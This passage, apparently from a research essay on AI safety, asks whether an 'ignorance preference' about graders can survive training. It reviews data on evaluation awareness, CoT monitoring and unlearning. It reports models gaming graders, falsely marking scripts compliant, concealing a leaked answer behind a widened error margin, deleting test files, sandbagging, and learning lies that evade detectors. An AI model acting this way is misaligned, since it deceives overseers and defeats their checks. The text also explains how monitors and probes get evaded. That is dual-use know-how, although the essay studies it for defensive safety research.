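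The rise was also uneven. Repeated responses to one prompt tend to be alike, so Bharadwaj and Kirk treat each benchmark result for each copy as worth about 200 independent responses. At a true rate of 5%, chance would typically move such a result by about 1.5 percentage points. The agreement among the five benchmarks is therefore better evidence than the size of any one increase. The developers did not release the responses from reinforcement learning, so outsiders cannot check whether responses that mentioned tests earned more reward.

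Schoen and Nitishinskaya briefly report a similar result from OpenAI, where models that had already had safety training reasoned more about the reward process after further capability training. Designers would likewise instil an ignorance preference before the competence training that might erode it. However, Schoen and Nitishinskaya have not yet investigated this result in depth, and ordinary safety training does not teach a model to leave its graders alone.

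### A model that started high

Anthropic found no comparable rise in Claude Mythos 5.1, according to the model's September 2026 system card, a safety report published with a new model. Throughout reinforcement learning, another Claude model flagged any reasoning about a grader or reward that the prompt had not mentioned. Mythos 5.1 already reasoned about graders in most of the longer coding tasks at the start of training, and the rate stayed roughly constant. Anthropic tracked long and short attempts separately because longer attempts contain more reasoning about graders and the length of attempts changed during training.

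The flat rate is evidence against a strong reward for mentioning graders. In the toy model of erosion, training pushes hardest on a behaviour that occurs about half the time. If mentioning a grader had noticeably increased Mythos 5.1's reward, the rate should have climbed quickly from where it started. By then the habit may have made little difference to the reward. The model may also have made more use of its ideas about graders without writing about them more often.

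Anthropic does not explain the high starting rate. The OLMo results suggest that Mythos 5.1 may have learned to talk about graders by imitating text from other models, which Anthropic's training data includes. In environments that teach alignment and good conduct, the rate was much lower, around 5% at the end of training. Anthropic considers awareness more worrying in these environments, since a model that thinks about its alignment graders might behave well only to satisfy them.

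Anthropic also measured a behavior closer to seeking out excluded facts, counting attempts to get answers, reference solutions or hidden tests from outside the task's materials. In environments that Mythos 5.1 shared with other recent Claude models, each model made such attempts in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes, with Mythos 5.1 the lowest. The models made these attempts often even though they were seldom rewarded. Across a large family of coding environments, Mythos 5.1 cheated and received a reward for it in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models.

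Anthropic audited the environments in which Mythos 5.1 learned to operate a computer through its screen, and judged that around half rewarded hacking or left openings for it. Some showed the model a login screen without giving it a password, so training rewarded guessing. Anthropic removed the faulty environments from later training runs. The pressure on an ignorance preference would depend heavily on flaws like these, which developers may not notice until a model has learned to exploit them.

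### Filtering awareness out of the examples

If a model learns to talk about tests by imitating its training examples, developers could remove such talk from those examples. Apollo Research and OpenAI tried this in a small training run meant to reduce scheming, the covert pursuit of unintended goals. They used deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason from written rules before it acts. When selecting examples of the desired reasoning early in the process, they discarded every example that showed evaluation awareness. According to Hobbhahn, awareness still rose over the course of training.

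Hobbhahn takes this as a sign that awareness will appear by default in any modern model trained with reinforcement learning, not only when one company makes a mistake in its training tasks. The rise is more striking because the run was short. But the run taught safe behaviour, not general competence, and Hobbhahn gives no figure for the increase. Scenarios that tempt a model to scheme may also reward awareness unusually well, because a model that recognises the temptation as a test can guess which response will score best.

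For an ignorance preference, the result mainly suggests that preparing the AI before reinforcement learning may not be enough. Designers could give the engineering AI thousands of worked examples that never mention a load test. It would still know from pretraining that engineers test brackets, and reinforcement learning could teach it to think about that again.

### Larger models

Awareness of being tested might also increase with model size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) examined models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters, using their internal activity rather than what they wrote. The researchers recorded each model's activity on prompts that implied a test and on prompts that implied ordinary use. The difference between the two averages gave them a probe, a simple measure of how test-like the activity looks. When they tried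 the probe on other prompts, it separated the two kinds better in larger models, and the improvement followed a power law.

The evidence for that law is weaker than it sounds. The paper counts 15 models from four families but names only ten in those families. The researchers left out Alibaba's Qwen models, which showed no increase with size, because they suspected that Qwen's training data had included some of the test material. They also chose the best-performing layer of each network. Larger networks usually have more layers, and so more chances for one to score well by luck.

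The study compared finished models of different sizes, so even a reliable law would not show what competence training does. It would suggest that larger models have more of the information needed to recognise a test, whether or not they tend to think about it. Designers who gave a larger model an ignorance preference would then be relying on it to keep more knowledge out of use.

### The record since late 2025

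System cards track verbalised awareness from one Claude model to the next, but it is hard to infer its causes from them because each release changes the data, the training and often the tests. Hobbhahn first saw this awareness in Claude Sonnet 3.7, which raised the possibility of a test unprompted in about 1% or 2% of cases. Hobbhahn attributes Claude Sonnet 4.5's higher awareness mostly to alignment training, and o3's to capability training. Anthropic then reported that awareness rose during Claude Opus 4.5's training to about the same level as in Sonnet 4.5, despite a different training procedure.

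Claude Mythos Preview mentioned tests about 30% more often than Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's behavioural audit, a large set of simulated conversations and tasks. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the findings, Anthropic attributed this mainly to the model refusing more often and wording its refusals differently. A rise in verbalised awareness may therefore partly reflect a change in how models word refusals. In Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found verbalised awareness "significantly higher than in prior models", though it has had only modest effects on behaviour so far.

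Verbalised awareness did not rise with every release. In the audit of Mythos 5.1, it was in line with that of earlier models. But this measure can miss much of a model's awareness. Anthropic had already reported that Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 often recognised tests or reasoned about grading without always saying so.

Anthropic looks for unverbalised awareness with a tool described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). One part of the tool describes a snapshot of a model's internal activity in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activity from the description. The two parts learn together to make the reconstruction accurate, so the description must carry information about the activity, but the training doesn't guarantee that the description is true.

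Measurements of internal activity show a clearer increase among the newest models. For each audit transcript, a judge rates how strongly the model's internal activity links awareness of being tested to a specific choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the share of transcripts in which the judge found such a link.

| Model | Transcripts in which awareness of a test shaped a choice |
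|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

Mythos 5.1 mentioned tests about as often as its predecessors, but an internal measure of its awareness was slightly higher than for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how the awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or even whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

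*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small outside experiment that gave Claude models a task designed to tempt them into cheating. Adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. This suggests that the newer model made much more use of information about oversight when given it. However, the experiment covered a single task and took only a couple of days, and peralice chose the line because it seemed the most likely to reveal a difference.

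OpenAI found far less metagaming in real use than in tests. By manual review, it confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of recent conversations with Codex, its coding agent. In a sample of ChatGPT traffic, it confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of the model's turns. The automatic filter may have missed some cases, but most everyday requests seem to give a model little reason to think about who is grading it. OpenAI's safety training sharply reduced verbalised metagaming in the log scenario, although the model may only have learned to stop writing about it.

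## The difference between not knowing and refusing to say

It was unclear whether o3 had stopped thinking about graders or only stopped writing about them, and the same doubt would arise for an AI with an ignorance preference. The argument's fourth premise is that competence training tends to leave a shallow refusal, in which the AI declines to discuss the excluded facts but still uses them.

### One program, four explanations

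Suppose the engineering AI also writes software that turns drawings into instructions for a cutting machine. Some drawings give measurements in millimetres and others in inches, but the hidden tests for this software use only millimetres. After months of training, the AI's programs handle millimetres perfectly but often get inches wrong. When a reviewer asks what the tests cover, the AI replies that it has no view of its grader.

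The reply could be true. Programs that mishandled inches passed as often as programs that didn't, so training never corrected the carelessness. The AI would then have a habit that suits the tests without knowing anything about them, which is a form of bypass.

The AI might instead know what the tests cover without having looked for that information. If it can see the scores of its earlier programs, it may have noticed that mistakes with inches did not lower them. It would then have the excluded facts without having broken a rule against seeking them.

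If the AI had this knowledge but did not use it, its programs would handle inches as well as if it lacked the knowledge. The faulty programs are evidence against this explanation, but they don't rule it out, because the AI could be bad at inches anyway.

In a shallow refusal, the AI knows that the tests contain no inches and neglects the conversion for that reason, but still says it has no view. An AI with a blind habit would tell the reviewer the same thing.

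### Why training would favour silence

A small extension of the toy model shows how a penalty for talking can produce this result. Let u be the probability that the AI uses the excluded facts on a task, and v the probability that it mentions them when it does. Using them raises the pass rate by Δ. A monitor reads what the AI writes and deducts c points for every mention. The expected reward is

s + u(Δ − cv),

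and the gradients for the parameters that control u and v are

u(1 − u)(Δ − cv) and −v(1 − v)uc.

The second gradient is always negative, so training discourages mentions. The first is negative only while cv is greater than Δ. Once mentions are rare enough, the benefit of using the facts outweighs the expected penalty, so training encourages using the facts.

The table below follows an AI that starts with both probabilities at 50%, with Δ = 0.10, c = 0.5 and the same learning rate for both parameters.

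| Chance of mentioning the facts when using them | Tasks on which the AI uses the facts | Tasks on which the monitor sees a mention |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 20% | 39% | 8% |
| 7.6% | 50% | 4% |
| 1.4% | 90% | 1% |

The developers see mentions fall from 25% of tasks to 1%. Over the same period, use of the facts dips and then climbs to 90%. An AI that starts by using the facts on only 1% of tasks follows a similar course much more slowly, as in the original toy model.

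Losing the knowledge would also be a larger change than keeping quiet about it. The engineering AI uses what it knows about software testing when it writes tests for clients, so updates that removed this knowledge would lower its reward on those tasks. A habit of not mentioning hidden tests affects only a few sentences. Schoen and Nitishinskaya similarly suggest that in alignment training, a model that guesses wrongly what a scenario rewards may more easily adjust its guess slightly than start reasoning from the motives its developers intended.

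By 2024, researchers had found that safety training often changed little beyond the first few words of a chatbot's response. A model that normally refused a harmful request might therefore comply if someone wrote the beginning of a compliant answer for it. This gave some reason to expect shallow changes from training, but those models are now obsolete, and the finding is mainly of historical interest.

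The toy model assumes that an AI can use facts just as well without stating them. That is plausible for a simple fact such as "the tests use millimetres". But if the AI needs many written steps to work out what a grader checks, staying silent also lowers its reward. The model also assumes that someone penalises the AI for stating these facts. Without that penalty, there is no particular reason for the refusal to survive training, and o3 wrote openly about graders before its safety training.

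### When training reaches the chain of thought

Developers may try to penalise only a model's final answers and leave its chain of thought (CoT) alone, so that they can still read it for signs of trouble. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* found that penalising the output can make the chain of thought less revealing too. A model had to work out whether a new object would set off a detector. It reasoned in its chain of thought, then gave an answer with a short explanation, and the researchers penalised the word "detector" in that output. The model still had to reason about the detector to solve the puzzle, whatever words it used.

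Penalising the reasoning itself is riskier. According to *The Most Forbidden Technique*, a commentary on OpenAI's research, models under enough of this pressure learn to hide their intentions in the chain of thought.

Anthropic has accidentally applied such pressure more than once. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* collects the incidents from Anthropic's reports. A technical error let the system that assigned rewards see the chain of thought in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes, and the same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, concentrated near the end of training. The reward process could also see Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted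 to avoid this.

It is hard to tell how much these mistakes changed. Redwood Research guesses that Claude models put noticeably less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's models do, but that the mistakes are not the main reason. Claude sometimes reasons in its answer, which training routinely grades, and it may carry the resulting habits back into its chain of thought. Redwood Research also expects such training to change how readily a model writes down unnecessary thoughts more than it changes the model's ability to solve hard problems without writing out its reasoning.

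*excerpts and notes on mythos model card* reports on cases in which models continued actions that compromised a piece of research. Mythos Preview's output failed to match its reasoning in 65% of these cases, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6 and 8% for Sonnet 4.6. All three models had gone through the faulty training, so that accident alone does not explain the difference. Where the two did not match, someone reading the reasoning would have learned something that the output concealed.

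OpenAI considers the reasoning of today's models generally easy to monitor, but warns that this may not last. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 controls the contents of its reasoning more reliably than any earlier Claude model except Mythos Preview. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model's chain of thought may become harder to monitor.

### Gone, or gone silent

Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared o3 at the end of its capability training with the version OpenAI released. They measured how often the model's written reasoning contained metagaming.

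| Scenario | End of capability training | Released model |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to falsify safety logs | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| A coding task that is impossible to complete | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| A test on which a high score blocks deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% |

In the log scenario, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% of responses to 0.7%, and metagaming fell too. These results do not settle what happened to the reasoning, because a model might leave the logs alone either because it had stopped thinking about graders and cared about honest records, or because it privately recognised the scenario and knew which answer its graders wanted. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet distinguish the two, but were working on ways to do so.

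If safety training had taught o3 a general rule against mentioning graders, metagaming should have fallen in all three scenarios. In the impossible coding task, which tests whether a model falsely claims to have finished, the metagaming rate barely changed. In the deployment scenario it more than doubled, and deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. The large drop in the log scenario may therefore reflect something o3 learned about situations like that one. That would be a poor basis for an ignorance preference, which has to cover graders of every kind.

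For now, o3's openness in the other scenarios is useful because researchers can check a method for detecting hidden metagaming against a model that still writes its metagaming down. They would lose that check if models stopped writing it down.

### Four tests

Asking the AI is the easiest test but also the weakest, because an AI with a shallow refusal still has the knowledge and simply gives the reassuring answer. The other tests look for the knowledge inside the AI, change what it believes about its grader, or measure how quickly the knowledge returns with a little training. The table shows what each test might find in the cutting software case.

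| What the AI has | Its internal activity | Its programs after it learns that the tests now use only inches | Its progress when retrained to describe the old tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No knowledge of the tests | No sign of the tests | Could change, because it now has the information | Slow |
| A blind habit | Little or no sign of the tests | Still poor with inches | Slow |
| Knowledge it does not use | Signs of the tests | Good with both units, as before | Fast |
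| A shallow refusal | Signs of the tests | Good with inches, careless with millimetres | Fast |

No single column separates all four cases. Internal activity and retraining show whether an AI has the knowledge, but they give the same result for an AI that sets it aside and one that exploits it. Changing the tests separates those two, but gives information to an AI that had none.

### Looking inside the model

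Researchers can search a model's internal activity for concepts that its text leaves out. Anthropic did this for Mythos Preview in its behavioural audit, after removing transcripts in which the scenario mentioned testing. It found some form of evaluation awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns, most of it unverbalised, and another 9.4% of turns were ambiguous. In about 2,700 turns of ordinary coding work inside the company, it found unverbalised awareness in seven and verbalised awareness in none.

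Anthropic also found rare cases during training in which Mythos Preview's internal activity pointed to a grader that its text never mentioned. In one, the model had to complete a task without macros, which are small built-in programs. It used macros anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to the top of its script, which falsely claimed otherwise and had no other effect. The tool that describes internal activity in words produced phrases such as "compliance marker" and referred to what the grader probably checked. This comes close to the case of the cutting software, because the output was shaped for a checker that the text never mentioned. But Anthropic did not test whether this internal activity caused the false marker.

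A case from Claude Mythos 5 shows why the visible explanation can be a poor guide. A coding agent found the finished solution to its task in the project's history, which the task did not forbid it to consult. In its reasoning, the agent acknowledged the solution, then justified copying a name from it by saying the name was reasonably concise. It did not mention the solution in its final report. The internal description at that point referred to reasoning that had to look like "good engineering practice" and not just "matching the grader".

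Anthropic warns that these descriptions can be hallucinated, and that they show which concepts a model associates with its situation, not whether it is acting on them. Different tools can also give conflicting results. When Mythos Preview deleted a test file that its own change had broken, the verbal descriptions mentioned grading for roughly 10% of the text, while a second method, which breaks activity into separate features, showed no sign of a grader. Anthropic trusted the descriptions more and suspected that its set of features was too small. A developer with only the second method would have concluded that the model was not thinking about grading.

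### Suppressing the awareness

Researchers can test whether hidden awareness affects a model's behaviour by suppressing it and seeing what changes. They find a pattern of activity that goes with a concept, for example by comparing the model's activity for "this is a test" and "this is a conversation", then push the activity in the opposite direction while the model runs.

Anthropic tried 14 such patterns on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in scenarios that gave the model a chance to do something clearly wrong, such as deleting evidence during a gap in monitoring.

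| Scenarios | Responses that normally mention a test | Misaligned actions normally | Misaligned actions with awareness suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 varied temptations | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the pattern |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Chances to assist financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Suppressing ten random features of the same strength produced no misaligned actions on the first set, so the increase was probably not just the result of disturbing the network. However, the highest figures come from the most effective of many patterns, and most patterns gave 5% or less. In the research scenarios, "a few percent" means only one or a few responses out of 50.

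In one example, Sonnet 4.5 normally refused to delete incriminating files and did not mention a test. With the test-related pattern suppressed, it deleted them. This suggests that unspoken awareness of being tested had contributed to the refusal, although the suppression may also have impaired the model's reasoning. Anthropic points out that such awareness could improve behaviour even if the model isn't behaving strategically, perhaps by reminding it of its principles.

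An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to suppression, which removed nearly all its talk of tests and sometimes raised its rate of misaligned actions above that of the older Claude Sonnet 4, about 11% on the first set. The final version stayed below that rate under every pattern. Training therefore seems to have improved the model partly through awareness of tests and partly in other ways.

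Results for an early version of Mythos Preview were similar. Suppressing awareness moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mostly in cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model, and had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. Even then, Anthropic measured less misaligned behaviour than in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 without suppression.

Developers could run the same test on the engineering AI. If its programs handled inches better when developers suppressed its concept of a grader, the AI had been using that concept. If nothing changed, the AI might have a blind habit, or the developers might have suppressed the wrong pattern. In the Claude experiments, suppressing each pattern reduced talk of tests on the first set of scenarios, but often had little or no effect on what the model did. A pattern can evidently affect what a model says about a subject more than how it acts.

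### Changing the grader

A more direct approach is to change what the model believes its grader wants. In one simple example, researchers asked a copy of o3 from late in training for a random odd number and left in view a stray block of data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model answered 4. But models may distrust information that someone places in front of them, so a model that ignores such information might still care about its real grader.

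Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, therefore changed the belief through training. They wrote realistic news articles, textbooks and papers that described two ways of processing a list in the programming language Python. One copy of the model trained on documents in which graders reward the first way and another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the second. A second copy trained on documents with the preferences reversed. The "grader gap" is

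(first copy's rate of using the first way) − (second copy's rate of using the first way).

If the first copy uses the grader's style in 80% of programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The conflict with another authority matters because, without it, a model might adopt the grader's style only on the assumption that users would like it too.

Over o3's capability training, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow, while gaps between other authorities stayed comparatively small. The researchers also gave copies of the model opposite beliefs about whether graders reward honesty or finishing a task no matter what. The belief strongly affected the honesty of a copy from late in training, both in the log scenario and in one where finishing a task meant breaking a promise to a supervisor, but it had much less effect on a copy from early in training.

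The method also gave sensible results on models whose tendencies the researchers already knew. Redwood Research had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to exploit flaws in grading. That version's average gap on the list-processing task was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

A working ignorance preference would produce no gap in the grader's favour, even in an AI that had just learned what its grader liked. Measuring that gap is therefore the best available test of whether an AI uses the excluded facts, but it can still miss bypass. Højmark and colleagues note that a model can exploit a grader through a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, without reasoning about reward. New beliefs about the grader would not change such a habit, so the gap would be close to zero. Developers would have to examine the programs themselves, using drawings in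 inches, to find the fault.

### How fast the knowledge returns

If an AI has lost some knowledge, it should have to learn it again from the beginning, but if the knowledge is only hidden, a little training might bring it back. Researchers have used this difference to test unlearning, the attempt to remove dangerous or private information from a trained model. Some unlearning methods aim only to make the model refuse to produce the information, so they closely resemble shallow refusal.

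Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, describe a result from Łucki and colleagues. A model answered 64.4% of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology correctly before unlearning and 29.9% afterwards, close to the 25% it would get by guessing. The researchers then trained it on five examples from the material it was supposed to keep. Its score on the hazardous questions rose to 62.4%, recovering about 94% of the drop.

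Feng and colleagues object that such tests may teach a model the knowledge they are meant to detect. They took a small model, Phi-1.5, that predated a set of questions about invented authors and so could not have known the answers. After training on questions about some of the authors, it did significantly better on questions about others. Facts about one invented person don't help answer questions about another, so the model must have picked up accidental patterns in how the questions were written.

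Tests that search for a special prompt have the same weakness. One such prompt raised an unlearned model's accuracy to nearly 55% on about 1,300 four-option questions. Encoding that many correct answers takes roughly 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits. The prompt was 100 tokens long, with each token chosen from about 32,000, so it could hold roughly 1,500 bits, enough in principle to contain the answers itself. In a separate experiment, Feng and colleagues optimised a prompt on a model that had memorised the biology questions. Placing that prompt before the same questions raised the original model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%.

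The objection is weaker against the result with five examples, because five examples of permitted material can hardly teach a model more than a thousand answers about hazardous biology, although they might restore a general ability to handle the question format. Feng and colleagues themselves treat that five-example result as a sign of weak unlearning. They also found that retraining generally works faster when its format matches the one used for unlearning, so a slow recovery may only mean that the tester chose the wrong format.

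Developers could retrain both the engineering AI and a second model that had never worked with the hidden tests to describe those tests. If the engineering AI learned much faster than the second model, it probably knew about the tests already. This comparison would work for specific facts, such as the missing inches, but it would be much harder for general facts about graders, because any capable model will have read about those in pretraining.

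Removing the relevant documents would not necessarily help. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun et al., 2026) separates removing the influence of particular examples from removing the concept behind them. A model that has never seen two particular circles can still recognise them if its training data contains many other circles. Likewise, an AI that had never read its own company's test files could infer a good deal about them from everyone else's.

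### Whether restraint is enough

An AI that knows about its graders might still be safe if it reliably declined to use the knowledge. On this view, the first row of the table of tests is an unrealistic goal for a model that begins with human text, and the third row is good enough. Højmark and colleagues allow for such a model when they distinguish metagaming from reward-seeking, since a model might think about its overseers and then ignore their preferences or even act against them.

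The suppression tests give this view some support. Sonnet 4.5 did nothing wrong in the financial crime scenarios whether or not Anthropic suppressed its awareness of being tested, so its good behaviour did not seem to depend on what it believed about its overseers. But the model had ethical reasons to behave well in those scenarios. An engineering AI has no comparable reason to prefer a bracket or a program designed without knowledge of the tests, unless its designers manage to give it one.

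An earlier version of Mythos Preview was instructed not to read database records that contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it ran a search that was too broad and saw the answer. Its internal activity suggested that this was an accident. It then submitted the leaked number without saying where it came from, and widened the margin of error so that the result would look "tight but not implausibly tight". Anthropic has not seen this kind of cover-up in the final version.

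The model had obeyed the instruction not to look, but still used what it saw. It even used the answer to appear ignorant, by choosing the wider margin. Designers who ask an AI for restraint could likewise get brackets made just heavy enough to avoid suspicion, and nobody can confirm real restraint from one piece of work.

Developers could compare three copies of the engineering AI to check whether the preference keeps it from using what it knows about the hidden tests. Documents mixed into training would teach one copy that the tests use only millimetres and a second that they use only inches. The third would learn nothing about the tests. If the preference works, all three should make the same mistakes at the same rates. A difference between the first two would show that what they learned about the tests still affects their work, however they describe their reasoning. If all three neglected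 inches, the cause would be a habit from earlier training.

The comparison would need many programs to be convincing. If none of 300 programs exploits the tests, the true rate could still be about 1%. It would also need tasks on which the excluded facts are very useful, because an AI that refrains from using them for a small gain might still use them for a large one. Developers would have to repeat the comparison while suppressing the AI's awareness of being tested, in case it held back only because it recognised the experiment.

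Mythos 5.1 was significantly less likely than Claude Opus 5 to use leaked answers from its coding environment without telling the user, but about as likely as other earlier models. Anthropic does not say what caused the difference. An ignorance preference would have to keep such cases very rare throughout competence training, so developers would need to run the comparison on copies of the model saved at several points, including the end.

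## Ways to protect an ignorance preference during training

Developers could compare saved copies of the engineering AI to see whether its ignorance preference had started to fail, but that would not stop it from failing. The argument's last premise is that every known protection either fails under continued training or reduces competence too much. Nobody appears to have tested any protection on an ignorance preference, so the evidence on whether protections fail comes from experiments with other dispositions, such as honesty, and other kinds of knowledge, such as biology.

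### Practice throughout training

If competence training rewards the AI for opening the load-test file, developers can add tasks that reward it for leaving the file closed. A similar method mostly worked for training models to say "I don't know", where the grader could identify the unsolvable problems. Developers could grade these tasks with equal certainty by planting decoy files that look like the load test but contain nothing useful and record every visit.

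Suppose a share m of tasks contain a decoy and opening one costs c points, while opening a real file raises the pass rate by Δ. If the AI can't tell the two apart, training discourages it from opening either as long as

mc > (1 − m)Δ.

With decoys on 10% of tasks and Δ = 0.10, the penalty must exceed 0.9, which is nearly the whole reward for a passing bracket. Developers could easily use a penalty that large, because an AI that leaves the files alone never incurs it.

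However, decoys make another fact about training useful to the AI, namely which files are decoys. With a fine of 2, an AI that opens every file loses 0.11 points per task on average, and an AI that opens none breaks even. An AI that recognises decoys and opens only the real files gains 0.09. This practice therefore rewards the awareness that the preference is meant to prevent. It might still work if the AI never came close to recognising a decoy, but o3 became about ten times as likely to recognise alignment tests during training that included no such tests.

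Developers can also anchor the AI to an earlier copy that still had the preference. They subtract from the reward β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the AI's choices have moved from the copy's. In the toy model of erosion, this stops the decline at a definite point. If the copy opens the file with probability q₀, training settles at the probability q for which

q / (1 − q) = e^(Δ/β) × q₀ / (1 − q₀).

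If a copy opens the file on 1% of tasks and Δ is 0.10, the AI ends up opening it on 2.7% of tasks when β is 0.1, 60% when β is 0.02, and 99.6% when β is 0.01.

A strong anchor limits useful learning just as much. If an honest design technique also raised the pass rate by 0.10 and the copy used it on 1% of tasks, the AI would use it on only 2.7% after training. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) doubt that strong anchoring is practical for the largest models, because developers of reasoning models use ever smaller values of β.

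### Teaching the preference last

Developers could instead finish competence training first and teach the preference afterwards, so that no later reward erodes it. Some evidence suggests that a disposition can be taught late. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models on ordinary text plus invented documents about AI systems that behave well. They then tested the models on thousands of scenarios, each offering one aligned and one misaligned action. Adding the documents throughout pretraining cut misaligned choices from 45% to 9%.

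All the models then went through the same conversation and safety training. Afterwards, the model trained on the documents throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for a model trained on them only in a short extra stage at the end of pretraining, so introducing the documents late made little difference.

The slight rise from 9% to 13.2% came from later training that did not target the same behaviour. Tice and colleagues suggest this was because the safety examples dealt with misuse by people, not deception or power-seeking by the AI. The later training also included no reinforcement learning and did not reward misaligned choices. The experiment therefore shows that a disposition can mostly survive training on other subjects, which is much easier than surviving training that rewards the AI for abandoning it.

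An AI that acquires an ignorance preference at the end of training already knows about its graders, so the preference has to work by restraining it from using what it knows. The AI may also be in the habit of thinning brackets in the directions that the load test doesn't measure. Training it not to open the file would not remove that habit.

The final training can also fail to teach what its designers intend. OpenAI warns that a model could pass through alignment training by reasoning about what the feedback rewards. An AI that has spent months learning what graders want could work out that these graders want it to appear indifferent. Training may also continue after this stage. OpenAI notes that developers turn misbehaviour caught in real use into new evaluations and then try to improve the model's results on them, which can again select for awareness of oversight.

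### Penalising knowledge inside the model

A penalty for mentioning graders rarely applies if models seldom mention them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that when six open models answered prompts from MASK, a test of honesty, at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no stated awareness of being tested.

If a model doesn't mention being evaluated, that is also poor evidence that it doesn't know. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6. The rate of spontaneous mentions of being evaluated fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, but when the institute asked afterwards whether the interaction had been an evaluation, the detection rate rose from 12.5% to 45.5%.

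Developers would therefore have to penalise signs of the knowledge in the AI's internal activity. In a comment on *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, Christiano describes such methods as a game between the model and an adversary, a second system that tries to extract the forbidden facts from the model's intermediate states. Training adjusts the model so that the adversary fails.

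The game makes sense only if the adversary doesn't already know the facts. An adversary that knows what reviewers like can describe their tastes correctly even if the engineering AI knows nothing about them. The formal solution is to make the forbidden fact a random quantity that the adversary cannot observe directly. For the load test, developers could draw three new angles at random for each training run. If the adversary named the angles correctly more often than it would by chance, it must have got them from the AI.

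They cannot do the same for facts about people in general because, as Christiano points out, nobody can repeat the whole training process in many worlds where humans are different. They could instead train the adversary to answer questions about people using the model's internal states, but the adversary might learn the answers from its own training. Giving the adversary less time or computing power would make that harder, but it would also help a model that does know about people obscure the knowledge well enough to beat the adversary.

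*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the workings of neural networks, notes that low accuracy from a simple probe can mean either that the information is absent or that the probe is too weak to find it. A developer who trains a model until a probe fails can't tell from the failure which has happened.

### Honesty or evasion

Cundy and Gleave tested what happens when a detector that looks for signs of lying in a language model's internal activity influences its training. They simulated raters who valued an undetected lie at 2 points, a true answer at 1 and a detected lie at −1. An undetected lie therefore scored higher than the truth, much as the engineering AI would do better by using the excluded facts.

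If the detector catches a share d of lies, an average lie is worth

2(1 − d) − d = 2 − 3d,

which is less than the value of a true answer whenever d exceeds one third. By this sum, even a mediocre detector should make honesty the better policy. But when Cundy and Gleave used reinforcement learning and a detector that caught less than about 70% of lies, the models typically lied in more than 85% of their answers. The models tried many answers, and training reinforced the kinds of lie that the detector missed.

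The toy model's rule for fines has the same flaw, because it treats the chance of detection as fixed. If the AI can consult the excluded facts in several ways, training will favour the ones the monitor seldom catches. Fines calculated from the monitor's initial success rate are therefore too low, and no fine is large enough if the monitor can't detect one of the useful methods at all.

Training produced honest models when the detector was accurate enough or when a strong anchor kept the model close to an honest copy. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, models gave undetected lies in roughly 90% of answers under weak anchoring, but strong anchoring brought lying close to zero. Models also lied far less, in under 25% of answers at realistic detection rates, when they learned from a fixed set of paired answers instead of trying out their own. Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector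 that catches more than 90% of lies, little exploration, a strong anchor and a separate detector kept out of training. Reinforcement learning for competence relies on exploration, so developers could follow this advice only in a separate training stage.

Penalising internal signs of a behaviour does not always teach a model to hide them. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) had a small model write several replies to abusive comments and used a probe to choose the least and most toxic. Training on these pairs reduced toxic replies from 23% to 14%. New probes could still identify toxicity after training (AUC 0.93). The AUC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen toxic reply higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. When a classifier that read only the text chose the pairs instead, new probes had an AUC of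 0.77.

That result comes from one run of a model with a billion parameters, and the training again used fixed pairs. Wehner and Fritz also cite Gupta and Jenner, who found that models can learn to evade simple probes during reinforcement learning but that some more elaborate probes resist this. Toxicity is easier to study than awareness of graders, because anyone can check the replies for it.

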